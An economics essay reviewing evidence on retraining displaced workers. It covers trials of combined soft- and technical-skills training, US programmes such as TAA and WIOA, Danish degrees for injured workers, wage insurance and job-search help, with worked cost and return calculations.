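In a trial in Cairo, reported in *Are Soft Skills Enough?*, Osman and Speer (2025) randomly assigned college-educated participants to four weeks of training in soft skills, technical skills or an equal mix of both. In their first jobs, the technical and mixed groups earned about 15 percent more than the soft skills group. In the longer term, the mixed group earned 20 to 27 percent more than the other two.

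Osman and Speer interpret this result as complementarity, and it is the most direct experimental support for teaching both kinds of skill. Another possible explanation is that the half-courses covered the most useful material. The gains are also relative to the other courses, so adding up the separate value of each skill would require a comparison with untrained graduates.

The course labels also may not match the distinction between technical and social skills. The technical course taught Microsoft programs and English, while the soft skills course covered topics such as grooming and time management. English is arguably closer to a social skill than grooming is. Osman and Speer suggest that the mixed group may have done well by getting jobs that require spoken English, perhaps with better employers. If English gets a graduate an interview and good presentation helps her pass it, the two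 skills reinforce each other in hiring rather than in teamwork.

A Colombian trial did include an untrained group. Barrera-Osorio, Kugler and Silliman (2020), in *Hard and Soft Skills in Vocational Training*, studied a foundation's courses in Cali for service jobs such as cashier, security guard and cooking assistant. A lottery admitted 451 of the 663 applicants, who were 26 years old on average and mostly women. One version of each 160-hour course had 100 hours of technical training and 60 of social skills training, and the other had the reverse. Social workers taught the social skills, which included communication, teamwork and work ethic.

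Overall, an offer of training raised the chance of having a formal job by about 8 percentage points and monthly pay by about $21, counting people without formal work as earning nothing. The programme cost $176 per person, so the extra pay covered the cost in about eight months. The table shows the estimated effects of each version soon after the courses ended, compared with no training.

| Emphasis of the course | Chance of formal employment | Days worked per month | Monthly pay |
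|---|---|---|---|
| Social | +11 points | +1.7 | +$21 (could be chance) |
| Technical | +15 points | +3.9 | +$39 |

The technical version's lead disappeared within 6 to 12 months. In the working paper, Barrera-Osorio and colleagues conclude that social skills help people keep their jobs. In the abstract of the published article, however, Barrera-Osorio, Kugler and Silliman (2023) report only that the two groups ended up doing equally well. They later found that the pandemic recession wiped out the programme's gains.

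This design cannot detect complementarity between the two kinds of teaching. Suppose that T hours of technical and S hours of social teaching raise pay by

bT + cS + dTS

where d measures complementarity. T times S is 6,000 in both versions, so d drops out of the comparison, which leaves 40(b − c). The trial therefore shows which kind of hour was worth more, and nothing about whether the two reinforce each other. A third version with 80 hours of each would have helped, because its effect would differ from the average of the other two by 400d. Chioda, Contreras-Loya and colleagues (2023), in *Making Entrepreneurs*, have the same problem with their trial of business training for Ugandan students, in which one course was about 75 percent hard skills and 25 percent soft skills and the other was the reverse.

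*Living Up to Expectations* (Acevedo, Cruces and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in the Dominican Republic that randomly divided young applicants into three groups. One received vocational training, soft skills training and an internship, another received only the soft skills training and internship, and the third received nothing. Comparing the two trained groups shows what vocational training adds for people who also learn soft skills. The trial cannot show whether vocational training adds less without soft skills training, because that would require a fourth group that received only the vocational training and internship.

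Trials in technical colleges have the opposite gap. All the students are already learning a trade, so these trials can show what social training adds to technical training but not what social training achieves on its own. One example is the Kenyan trial in *Soft-skills Training, Locus of Control, and Labor Market Outcomes of Youth* (Abay, Alzua and colleagues, 2026).

The Dominican results differ sharply by sex. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, women's employment and wages rose at first and then fell back, although their life skills and optimism stayed higher. Men's employment and wages stayed flat or fell in the short term, and the training had no long-term effect on them. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the training gave men expectations that the labour market did not meet. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues point out that the soft skills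 classes took place after hours, so young men may not have attended.

In Colombia, women gained less than men. The published article reports that the programme did not improve women's soft skills or their broader labour market outcomes. Because the two trials had opposite results for men and women, an agency has no good reason to reserve social skills courses for either sex.

### Social training and finding work

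In *Soft Skills or Hard Cash?*, Groh, Krishnan and colleagues compared four groups of female community college graduates in Jordan, but they paired social training with a wage subsidy instead of a technical course. One group received a voucher that would pay an employer the minimum wage for up to six months. Another was offered 45 hours of training in the soft skills that employers said graduates lacked. A third group got both offers and a fourth got neither. The voucher raised employment by 40 percentage points in the short run, while the training had no significant effect in three rounds of follow-up surveys.

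This result is discouraging for the idea that social training pays off once people have other skills, because these women already had a college qualification. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues suggest that the nine-day course was too short, but it was about twice as long as the average course in the region and only 15 hours shorter than the social part of the technical version in Colombia. A lack of jobs may be a better explanation, since unemployment among educated young people was persistently high across the Middle East and making applicants more confident doesn't create vacancies.

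Results were better in Israel. *Fostering Soft Skills in Active Labor Market Programs* (Schlosser and Shanan, 2022) evaluated a compulsory programme for unemployed people aged 20 to 50 who claimed income support. For two to seven months, participants met occupational trainers and attended group workshops on motivation, self-esteem and workplace situations such as accepting criticism and resolving conflicts. They also had help with their job search. After a year, 41 percent of participants were employed, compared with 33 percent of the control group, and savings on benefits had covered the programme's cost.

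Some of this effect came from extra visits to the employment office rather than from skills. Participants had to go three times a week instead of once, which made benefits more of a burden to claim and harder to combine with informal work. Among people who had just made a claim, employment rose by 6 points, mostly in the first few months, before the workshops could have taught them much. Schlosser and Shanan attribute this mainly to the extra visits. Employment rose by 14 points among people who had already been claiming for some time, gradually increasing as they went through the workshops.

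The programme also pushed some people off benefits without getting them into work. The share who no longer visited the employment office and had no formal income, from work or income support, was 7 percentage points higher than in the control group. Most of the new jobs were part-time, and earnings rose by an estimated 141 shekels a month, averaged over everyone in the programme. But the effects lasted, and five to six years later, just before the pandemic, participants were 37 percent less likely than the control group to be reporting to the employment office.

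### Whether adults learned the skills

A course can get people into work without making them better at dealing with others, so it matters whether researchers also measured that skill afterwards. Schlosser and Shanan surveyed 2,497 people, on average 15 months after random assignment. Participants were more confident about looking for work and coping with a job, and had higher self-esteem. Almost all the improvement was among the longer-term claimants.

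These are mostly measures of confidence. The questions about coping with a job covered collaborating with colleagues, but none of the scales tested how well people did it. The workshops may also have helped people find work, and having a job may then have made them more confident, rather than the other way round.

In Colombia, training raised self-rated organisational skill by only 0.06 standard deviations and self-rated communication by only 0.08, and both estimates are imprecise. The version with more social teaching may have improved communication by 0.12 standard deviations more than the technical version did. Participants were asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I can follow conversations". The questionnaire may have missed some improvement because it could not distinguish well between people with above-average social skills.

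Deming's wage estimates give a rough idea of what a change of this size is worth. In his main regression, one standard deviation more social skill goes with about 4.9 percent higher pay, so an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations would add about 0.6 percent, or $300 a year at the median wage of a bookkeeping clerk. Complementarity would add about another $115 for a clerk whose cognitive skill is one standard deviation above average. These figures are only a guide to scale, because the two studies measure social skill very differently. Still, even if people who already have a skill earn more for it, someone who gains a small amount of it on a course may see little increase in pay.

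Adults can probably improve some of these skills by taking a course, even if interpersonal skills barely change over an ordinary career. The clearest gains are in confidence and among people who start from a low level. The evidence would be much stronger if a trial tested social skills directly before and after a course. It could, for example, place people in randomly assembled teams, as Weidmann and Deming did to identify good team players.

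### Higher productivity without higher pay

In *Returns to On-the-job Soft Skills Training*, Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2021) worked with an Indian garment exporter to measure what workers produced. The company's sewing lines have 50 to 70 workers, most of whom repeat a single operation. At five factories in Bengaluru, 2,703 women signed up for an 80-hour course in subjects including communication, problem solving, time management and teamwork. The course ran for two hours a week over about a year.

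A lottery chose production lines and then workers on those lines. It assigned 1,087 women to the course and left 837 untrained on the same lines. The other 779 worked on lines with no trainees and served as the control group.

After the course, trainees produced about 13.5 percent more than the control group. The standard error is large, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent. The gain was larger when a trainee shared an operation with other workers, and larger still when one of them was also a trainee. Women on the same lines who did not take the course gained more than 80 percent as much as the trainees, although this estimate is less certain. Their gain is the best field evidence for the prediction of Deming's model that one worker's social skill also benefits her colleagues.

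The extra output came entirely from workers with higher technical grades. Their production rose by about 6 percentage points relative to their targets, while that of lower-graded workers hardly changed. Of all the trials, this one comes closest to showing that social training is worth more to people with technical skill. However, workers' grades were not assigned by the lottery. Factories tend to put higher-graded workers on difficult operations that several people share, and Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that this may be why those workers gained more. If so, lower-graded workers might have gained just as much in jobs with more teamwork.

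Trainees' pay rose by about half a percent, or 75 cents a month, which could be due to chance. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to be promoted, but the firm tied wages closely to legal minimums, and promotions often came with little or no raise.

The course cost the firm about $102,000, or $94 per trainee, including lost production and slightly higher wages. Eight months after the course ended, the extra output had brought in about $364,000, a net return of 256 percent. The extra wages paid to trainees and their colleagues came to about $10,000, or 3 cents for every dollar of extra output. The return is as uncertain as the productivity estimate behind it, but the firm almost certainly received most of the gain.

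Adhvaryu and colleagues think workers could not claim more because neither their employer nor its competitors could easily see how much they had improved. A displaced worker who has just finished a communication course would also have trouble proving at an interview that it had made her more productive. The results give employers a good reason to pay for social training, but give workers a weaker reason to pay for it themselves.

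### American sectoral programmes

Programmes that prepare people for jobs in a particular industry have produced much larger pay gains. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz, Roth and colleagues examined randomised evaluations of American programmes for low-wage workers and found that they raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent, and that the gains persisted. These programmes screen applicants, teach them occupational and soft skills, and provide support services. They also work with local employers to find well-paid occupations that need staff, according to MDRC, which evaluates social programmes.

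These programmes teach both kinds of skill, but their evaluations can't show whether the combination itself raises earnings, because they compare people who could join the whole programme with people who could not. The same 20 percent rise in earnings could come entirely from the technical course, or 15 points could come from contacts with employers and 5 from the course. It could also come from technical and soft skills training that work together but would have no effect separately.

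Testing every combination of four components would take 16 groups. A cheaper option is to compare the full programme with a version that leaves out the soft skills classes. This would show what the classes add to the other three components, which is most of what an agency needs to know, but not what effect they would have alone.

If a programme screens applicants before random assignment, the comparison is still fair because everyone in both groups has passed, but the result applies only to people who would pass. An agency that copied the courses and admitted everyone might see smaller gains, even if its teaching were just as good.

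Katz and colleagues also found that earnings in WorkAdvance, one of these programmes, rose because participants moved into better-paid industries and occupations, and not just because more of them had work. They think that training in skills participants could certify and take to other employers played a key role, as did lower barriers for people whom well-paid industries don't usually hire.

Certificates may help explain why these participants earned more after training while the Indian garment workers did not. But social training could also have lowered the barriers, for example by helping people through interviews. We cannot tell from the jobs participants moved into which part of the programme got them there.

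### From young trainees to displaced workers

Few people in these trials resemble a 50-year-old machinist. The Colombian applicants and Indian garment workers were in their mid to late twenties on average, and the Dominican trial was for young people. MDRC reports that most sectoral programmes serve low-income adults, many without a college degree, and that one well-known programme, Year Up, takes only people aged 18 to 24. The Colombian gains also came largely from formal employment, which most displaced workers in rich countries had before they lost their jobs.

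The Israeli participants are the closest in age, and their results suggest that timing matters. New claimants showed little improvement in skills, and many went back to work quickly. Someone who lost her job last month is probably more like them than like long-term claimants. An agency could therefore offer job-search help immediately and reserve confidence-building workshops for people still out of work several months later.

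The Indian results are mixed for experienced workers. Workers with higher technical grades gained most from the course, which is encouraging for a skilled machinist. But gains were largest among women rated lowest for leadership by the factories' personnel staff before the course, and the estimates imply no gain for those rated highest. A machinist who has spent 20 years training apprentices and settling disputes may have little to learn from a course like this.

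Paying people during training may matter as much as what they are taught. In Colombia, half of the trainees were in classes that paid $1.50 a day for transport and meals. Training had no detectable effect on employment for the other half. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues suggest that the unpaid trainees could not afford to take full advantage of the course, although the payment also rewarded attendance. Displaced workers may have more savings than these trainees, but they often have larger bills too.

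A percentage gain in pay can also leave people who used to earn more short of their old wage. Suppose a machinist earned $30 an hour before his plant closed and could now find work at $20. A programme that raised his pay by 20 percent would count as a success in a trial, but he would earn $24, still $6 an hour less than he used to. The same percentage gain would take someone who has never earned more than $15 an hour to $18.

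## The case for and against building retraining policy on combined skills

A wage premium for having both technical and social skills does not by itself justify a retraining programme. The case for one needs six premises:

1. Having both skills pays more than the sum of what each adds separately.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. Displaced workers can learn whichever skill they lack.
4. Their extra pay exceeds the cost of retraining.
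5. The premium survives when many people retrain.
6. Retraining helps displaced workers more than other assistance would.

The evidence that the labour market rewards combining social and technical skills mostly concerns cognitive rather than technical skill, and the premium is small. Generative AI could raise or lower that premium. Courses can make adults more confident and sometimes more productive, but few trials have tested whether they make people better at working with others. Even if all these questions were settled in favour of retraining, a programme could still cost more than it returned.

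Few people defend the whole argument. Deming's research underlies the first premise, but he criticises existing programmes. In a 2023 paper cited in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), he suggests that about 40 percent of participants in the main American programme go into low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant. The World Economic Forum has called for a "Reskilling Revolution" as machines take over manual jobs, as Humlum, Munch and Plato note in *Changing Tracks* (2023), and the OECD also urges governments to expand adult training. Randstad, a human-resources firm, comes closest to recommending the combination. According to a column in the Miami Herald, it describes the skills of the future as "AI fluency" plus human capabilities such as emotional intelligence. The columnist complains that Randstad names attractive traits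 without explaining how a laid-off worker can get from one job to another.

Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, doubts that public retraining works and that there will be enough good jobs to retrain for. Robert LaLonde is harder to classify as a supporter or a sceptic, because he co-wrote one of the most encouraging studies of courses for displaced workers, but in *The Case for Wage Insurance* (2007) he also argued for insuring their wages.

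### What it takes to replace a lost wage

Most of the earnings that long-serving workers lose after being displaced are lost to lower pay in their next job, not to the months without work. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, report that such workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early 1980s were still earning about 25 percent less than expected five years later.

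Missing skills seem to explain much of the fall in earnings after job loss. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in online vacancies to estimate how much technology had changed each occupation. They attribute 45 percent of the fall to technological change. Employers ask for new skills in a worker's old occupation, and people who lack them move to jobs that still use what they know but pay less. This is the best evidence against the view that "skills gap" is only a name for employers' unwillingness to pay. A summary of the research, also titled *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, suggests that retraining during unemployment may therefore have a role. But the 45 percent figure does not show which skills were missing or how much of the loss a course could recover.

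Replacing a lost wage through training is expensive. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a worker whose annual earnings fall from $30,000 to $25,000. If retraining earns a return of 7 percent a year, as ordinary schooling does, restoring the old earnings takes an investment of $5,000 / 0.07, or just over $70,000. That might cover 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in lost earnings.

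American programmes spend far less. By Jacobs and Canedy's figures, about 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers worth $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. A cheap course can still be a good investment, but Jacobson and colleagues think policymakers should expect a $3,000 course to raise earnings by only 2 or 3 percent.

Age also matters, because an older worker has fewer years in which to recover the cost. The net value of a course is

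δ × [1 − (1 + r)^(−N)] / r − C

where δ is the yearly gain in earnings, r is the interest rate, N is the number of working years left and C is the cost, including lost earnings. In Jacobson and colleagues' example, a course costs $10,000 and adds $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 2 percent. It is worth about $40,000 to a 30-year-old with 35 working years left and $15,700 to a 50-year-old with 15. The older worker would need to gain $3,900 a year to have the same incentive to enrol.

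### Which courses have paid

In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2002), the same three economists, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, estimated actual returns in Washington State. They followed about 97,000 people who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994 after at least three years with the same employer. About 16,000 of them earned community college credits, on average two-thirds of a year's worth.

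People who go back to college differ from those who don't, so the economists compared each worker's earnings before and after college, allowing each person's earnings to follow a separate trend. They found that completing even one credit was associated with an implausibly large rise in earnings. They attributed this mainly to the kind of person who enrols, and focused on how earnings rose with each additional credit.

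On this measure, a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. A year of technical courses, including academic mathematics and science, raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while other courses had very low and possibly zero returns. About a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly pay, and the rest from working more hours.

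The technical group included software development, trades such as air conditioner repair, and the health professions. Health courses often lead to jobs that need both technical and social skills, but the headline estimates do not separate them from other technical courses. Business and sales courses were in the low-return group, which is discouraging for a plan to teach technicians to deal with customers. But that group also included humanities, physical education and basic skills, so its low average is not a test of social training. The study also did not measure social skill, so it cannot show whether technical courses paid more for people who were good with others.

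Jacobson and colleagues later compared benefits with costs. The table gives the value of the benefits per dollar spent on a year of the average mix of courses. The costs in the last column also include the public subsidy and the economic cost of raising taxes to pay for it.

| | Benefit to the student per dollar | Benefit to society per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | $3.88 | $2.04 |
| Men 35 and over | $2.27 | $1.34 |
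| Women under 35 | $4.52 | $2.04 |
| Women 35 and over | $3.05 | $1.49 |

These figures assume the older group would work another 22 years. For a man with 15 years left, the same method gives about $1.75 for the student and $1.03 for society, which barely covers the cost. The calculation also seems to include the gain linked to simply enrolling, so the ratios may be too high.

For older men, the social return on technical courses was about 8 percent a year, while the return on other courses was negative. Yet displaced men earned about half of their credits in those other courses, and women nearly two-thirds. Better advice on which courses to take might therefore have raised returns without any new teaching. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that a larger subsidy would mostly attract people who expect to gain less, since those with the most to gain already have good reason to enrol.

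### How long the gains last

A course in a skill that employers want now may lose its value within a few years. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was an American programme that paid for up to three years of training for workers who lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring, and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used this difference to compare similar workers with different chances of approval. If the assignment of cases to investigators was unrelated to workers' prospects, the comparison is close to a randomised trial.

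Hyman studied about 300,000 workers. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while studying, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. But the yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suggests that the skills had become obsolete.

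The jobs trainees prepared for fit that explanation. Between 2001 and 2007, popular choices included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, and software can now do much of this work. Medical assistant and nursing aide were also popular. Social skill might have kept its value longer, but Hyman did not measure it.

Critics of TAA rely on a different evaluation. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* called the programme ineffective and costly after a 2012 study that matched participants with similar unemployed workers. According to Jacobs, participants still earned slightly less than the matched workers four years after losing their jobs. Hyman replies that the participants finished training during a severe recession, while the comparison group had looked for work earlier. Hyman adds that matching cannot remove every difference between the groups.

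Hyman's study is stronger because of its method and ten-year follow-up, but it only partly answers the complaint about cost. He estimates an annual return of 0 to 9.1 percent, which he considers a lower bound, partly because his estimates include people who qualified but never took up the benefits. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse in 2022.

#### Degrees for injured workers

Much longer training brought much larger gains in Denmark. Humlum and colleagues studied people who could no longer do physical work after an accident. Some Danish trade qualifications give direct entry to a bachelor's programme. An injured carpenter can start a degree in construction architecture, for example, while a landscape gardener would first have to finish high school. The researchers compared injured workers with and without this access. The two groups earned similar amounts before their accidents,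 and also after temporary injuries that did not lead people to retrain.

Injured workers who retrained earned 25 percent more than before their injuries. Similar workers without access to a degree ended up entirely on disability benefits. Humlum and colleagues put the return to society at 680 percent, and public spending on tuition and income support paid for itself four times over.

A displaced machinist who can find another job at $20 an hour should not expect such a return. Without a degree, he would take a lower-paid job rather than live on disability benefits for life, so he and the government both have less to gain from the degree. Danish students also pay no tuition and receive an income while they study. The results show that experienced manual workers can move into cognitive jobs, but after three or four years of study rather than six months.

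Successful students also built on what they already knew. In the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), Humlum says that no craft workers or coal miners in the data took up programming. This supports adding to a worker's existing technical skills, though the degrees mainly added cognitive skill.

Almost nobody over 50 enrolled. Only about 6 percent of people in their forties did, although Humlum and colleagues estimate that the subsidies would pay for themselves for 34 percent of that group. They calculate that a worker in this group who is on the margin of enrolling loses about $75,000 by not enrolling. An agency might therefore do more good by helping people in their forties enrol than by designing a new course.

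### American retraining in the 2020s

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) funds most federal retraining in the United States. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent estimate for workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. It matches people in about 108,000 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help, had worked in similar occupations and left the programme in the same year.

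Trainees from occupations with high AI exposure, such as customer service and office work, earned about $1,470 (roughly 14 percent) more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. Those who trained for other AI-exposed occupations gained less, about $1,040. In a revised abstract, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

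These returns look too high. A gain of $1,470 a quarter is $5,880 a year, more than twice the price of an average voucher. If a trainee also gave up half a year's pay from a $44,000 job, the total cost would be about $24,500 and the return about 24 percent a year, more than three times the return to ordinary schooling. The training may be that good, especially when employers are short of staff. But caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who seem more determined or better at dealing with others. Earnings in the two groups were similar before the programme, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The estimates cover only the first three quarters after training, so they cannot show whether the gains fade.

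Jacobs and Canedy draw a gloomier conclusion from the same programme's records. Only about 5 percent of participants received training, and among all participants with usable records, 27 percent returned to the same occupation. About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but some might have done so without training, because trainees had earned about half as much as other participants beforehand and people who enrol after an unusually bad year tend to recover anyway. Only 39 percent of trainees moved into work with fewer routine cognitive tasks, but trainees can benefit even if their new work is routine, as may be true of truck driving, the most common job after training.

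Older randomised trials support the sceptics. According to Jacobs, a trial of an earlier federal programme between 1987 and 1992 found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. A trial of WIOA's predecessor found no benefit from training within 30 months, though Jacobs calls that evidence inconclusive. Hyman's ten-year results show why a longer follow-up matters for training that keeps people out of work at first.

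The evidence is good enough to support substantial technical or health courses for people who want them. None of these studies measured social skill, so they do not show that adding a social skill to a technical one repays the cost.

### What happens when many people retrain

Wage studies measure the premium for having both skills at the current mix of workers, and a large programme would change that mix. The effect on pay depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with another. In the standard model,

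ln(relative pay) = constant − (1/σ) × ln(relative supply)

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity and relative supply is the number of workers with both skills divided by the number with only one. If σ is 1.6, a value assumed here for illustration, a 10 percent rise in relative supply lowers relative pay by about 6 percent.

That fall applies to the whole wage, not just the premium, so if technicians with both skills earn 10 percent more than other technicians, a 6 percent fall in their relative pay removes nearly two-thirds of the premium. The table shows how much would remain under other assumptions.

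| Elasticity of substitution | Premium left after a 10% rise in relative supply | Premium left after a 25% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.6% | None |
| 3 | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 5.2% |

Few programmes would be large enough to do this nationally. Suppose that a fifth of 160 million workers have both skills. Raising their relative supply by 10 percent would mean retraining about 2.5 million others. At 200,000 vouchers a year, that would take more than 12 years, even if every voucher paid for the missing skill. A local programme could do it much faster. In a town with 10,000 technicians, 2,000 of whom have both skills, retraining about 157 others would achieve the same 10 percent increase.

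Demand might also grow. Between 1980 and 2012, employment and pay both rose in American jobs that need mathematics and social skills, which a change in supply alone could not have caused. In Deming's model of task trading, better social skills also raise colleagues' pay, so teaching more people could make the skill more valuable to each of them. Part of any fall in relative pay would also come from other workers earning more, because technicians without social skills become scarcer. An agency that cares about everyone's pay therefore has less reason to worry about a shrinking premium than someone paying for the course does.

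#### Taking jobs from other applicants

Trainees may also get jobs that other people would have had. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 100 trainees, and a course raises the number of trainees hired from 40 to 60. A trial would show a 20-point rise in the trainees' employment rate, but if employers fill all 100 vacancies either way, 20 other applicants miss out and total employment does not change. Jacobs raises this concern about sectoral programmes, which have the best trial results but may change who gets good jobs without creating more of them.

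The best reply to the concern that retrained workers displace other jobseekers is that training can fill vacancies that would otherwise stay empty. Humlum and colleagues suggest that retraining for occupations in demand may displace fewer jobseekers than job-search help alone, which sends more people after the same vacancies. Their estimates of how many injured workers should retrain also held up in a model of the whole labour market that let wages adjust. But they studied people who would otherwise have left work. A programme for thousands of displaced clerks in one city would put more pressure on local wages.

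An agency can look for signs of a real shortage before it pays for courses. If employers have raised pay and still can't fill a job, new trainees are less likely to take work that other applicants would have got. But if employers have many applicants and mention communication skills only to narrow the field, a communication course may only change who gets hired.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. TAA offered it to older workers, first as a pilot and then permanently from 2009 (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the programme's age limit to compare workers just old enough to qualify with those just too young. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so the comparison gives strong evidence of how wage insurance affects people near the age limit.

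*Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that workers eligible for wage insurance were more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned more in the long term. Most of the long-term gain came from going back to work sooner. The programme also paid for itself, even under cautious assumptions.

For the machinist whose pay would fall from $30 an hour to $20, insurance that covered half of the difference for two years would pay $20,000, and he could start work immediately. If he instead spent a year on a course that cost $8,000, he would also give up $40,000 in pay. If his wage then rose by 20 percent to $24, he would gain $8,000 a year and need six years to recover the $48,000. If the gain faded evenly to nothing over ten years, he would recover only $40,000. With a 10 percent gain, closer to what older men in Washington got from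 a year of technical courses, he would need 12 years even if the gain never faded.

For a machinist of 58, wage insurance is clearly better. A machinist of 35 might do better with the course, because wage insurance tops up his pay for only two years, while a useful skill can raise it for decades. Wage insurance also doesn't help someone who cannot find a job.

Wage insurance could also lead workers to accept a poor job too quickly, or employers to offer less because they know the government will make up part of the difference. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, notes that its potential problems are easy to list and that many countries require severance pay instead. Severance pay avoids these incentives because it does not depend on the new wage, but it gives as much to someone who finds an equally good job the next week as to someone whose wage falls.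 The American results suggest that the drawbacks of wage insurance did not outweigh its benefits for older workers displaced by trade.

### Job-search help and employer-led training

Helping people look for work costs much less than teaching them a new skill. Jacobson and colleagues cite a review of randomised American trials from the 1980s, which found job-search help about as effective, on average, as retraining. Later results were mixed. In Washington, DC, participants earned about 10 percent more than a control group, while a similar programme in Florida had no effect. In the trial of WIOA's predecessor, intensive one-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings, but training did not.

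Many people in the early retraining trials received little training. In a Texas trial, 62 percent of men and half of women got only job-search help, so the comparison is partly between two versions of job-search help. Such help also cannot teach a skill that every suitable employer requires. It makes sense as the first offer to a bookkeeping clerk whose skills are still in demand nearby, but it will do less for a machinist whose trade has disappeared from the region.

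Employers can train people for jobs that already exist. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprenticeships had the highest success rate in WIOA, and a comparison with matched participants also favoured them. Yet in 2023–24 apprenticeships made up only 2 percent of the programme's training, and paid on-the-job training made up less than 10 percent. Part of the apprenticeships' success probably comes from employers choosing promising people, as Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge.

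Apprenticeships have an advantage for teaching social and technical skills together. A machinist learning to maintain robots has to explain faults to operators and ask colleagues for help, and her supervisor can see how well she does it. An employer learns much less from a certificate for a communication course. The main drawback is that firms have little reason to train displaced workers while cutting staff, which is when the most people need help.

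### What a programme should teach

An agency that still favours retraining could teach social skills to everyone, teach each person only the skill they lack, or train people for local vacancies. In the hypothetical trial used earlier, monthly pay is $2,200 with only the technical skill, $2,060 with only the social skill and $2,300 with both. Suppose half of an agency's clients have only the technical skill, half have only the social skill, and each can take one course. The last column shows the average gain if the skills were not complements, in which case people with both would earn $2,260.

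| Course | Gain for technical clients | Gain for social clients | Average gain | Average without complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social skill for everyone | $100 | $0 | $50 | $30 |
| Technical skill for everyone | $0 | $240 | $120 | $100 |
| The missing skill | $100 | $240 | $170 | $130 |

Teaching workers the skill they lack is best in both cases, mainly because the agency doesn't spend money teaching people what they already know. Complementarity accounts for only $40 of the $170. An agency can therefore adopt this policy without settling the dispute over whether the combination earns an extra premium.

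The hard part is finding out which skills a worker lacks. An agency can check a welding certificate, but a caseworker may not be able to tell in an hour's interview whether someone is good at settling disputes. The strongest argument for offering social training to everyone is that it avoids this difficult assessment and might teach skills useful in many jobs. But the training trials give little reason to expect large gains from a general course. A short trial placement with an employer would probably reveal more about a worker's skills than a questionnaire would.

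Training for local vacancies avoids teaching skills that nobody nearby wants, but some jobs are always vacant because they pay badly and people keep leaving. Deming's figure of 40 percent going into low-paid support jobs shows how a programme can meet employers' needs without doing much for its trainees. An agency could reduce this risk by training people only for jobs that pay above a set wage and asking employers to promise interviews before a course begins. It is harder to guard against the risk that a job in demand today may not be when the course ends. Short courses that add to existing skills carry less of this risk than long courses for a new occupation.

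American policy in 2026 is closest to training for local vacancies. Local boards run WIOA, and its participants choose from more than 75,000 courses, by Deming's count, without comparable information on their results. In the records that Jacobs and Canedy analysed, 56 percent of training was in occupational skills and 12 percent was "skill upgrading". After training, 16 percent of participants with a recorded job drove heavy trucks, and about 10 percent were registered or practical nurses. Nursing is the clearest case of retraining for both social and technical skills, but nurses need a licence and often years of study, so a $2,500 voucher covers only a small part of the cost.

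Proposals for reform mostly concern who gets help and how the government pays for it. The Century Foundation has proposed extending TAA's benefits to people who lose their jobs to technology, so that a clerk replaced by software would get the same help as one replaced by an office abroad. LaLonde and Sullivan want to change how community colleges fund technical and health courses, which cost more to run, and to direct retraining towards displaced workers who are ready for it. They would also let displaced workers who have found new jobs use federal student grants for part-time study. A bookkeeping clerk could then take a job, find out which skill her new employer would pay more for, and study it in the evenings.
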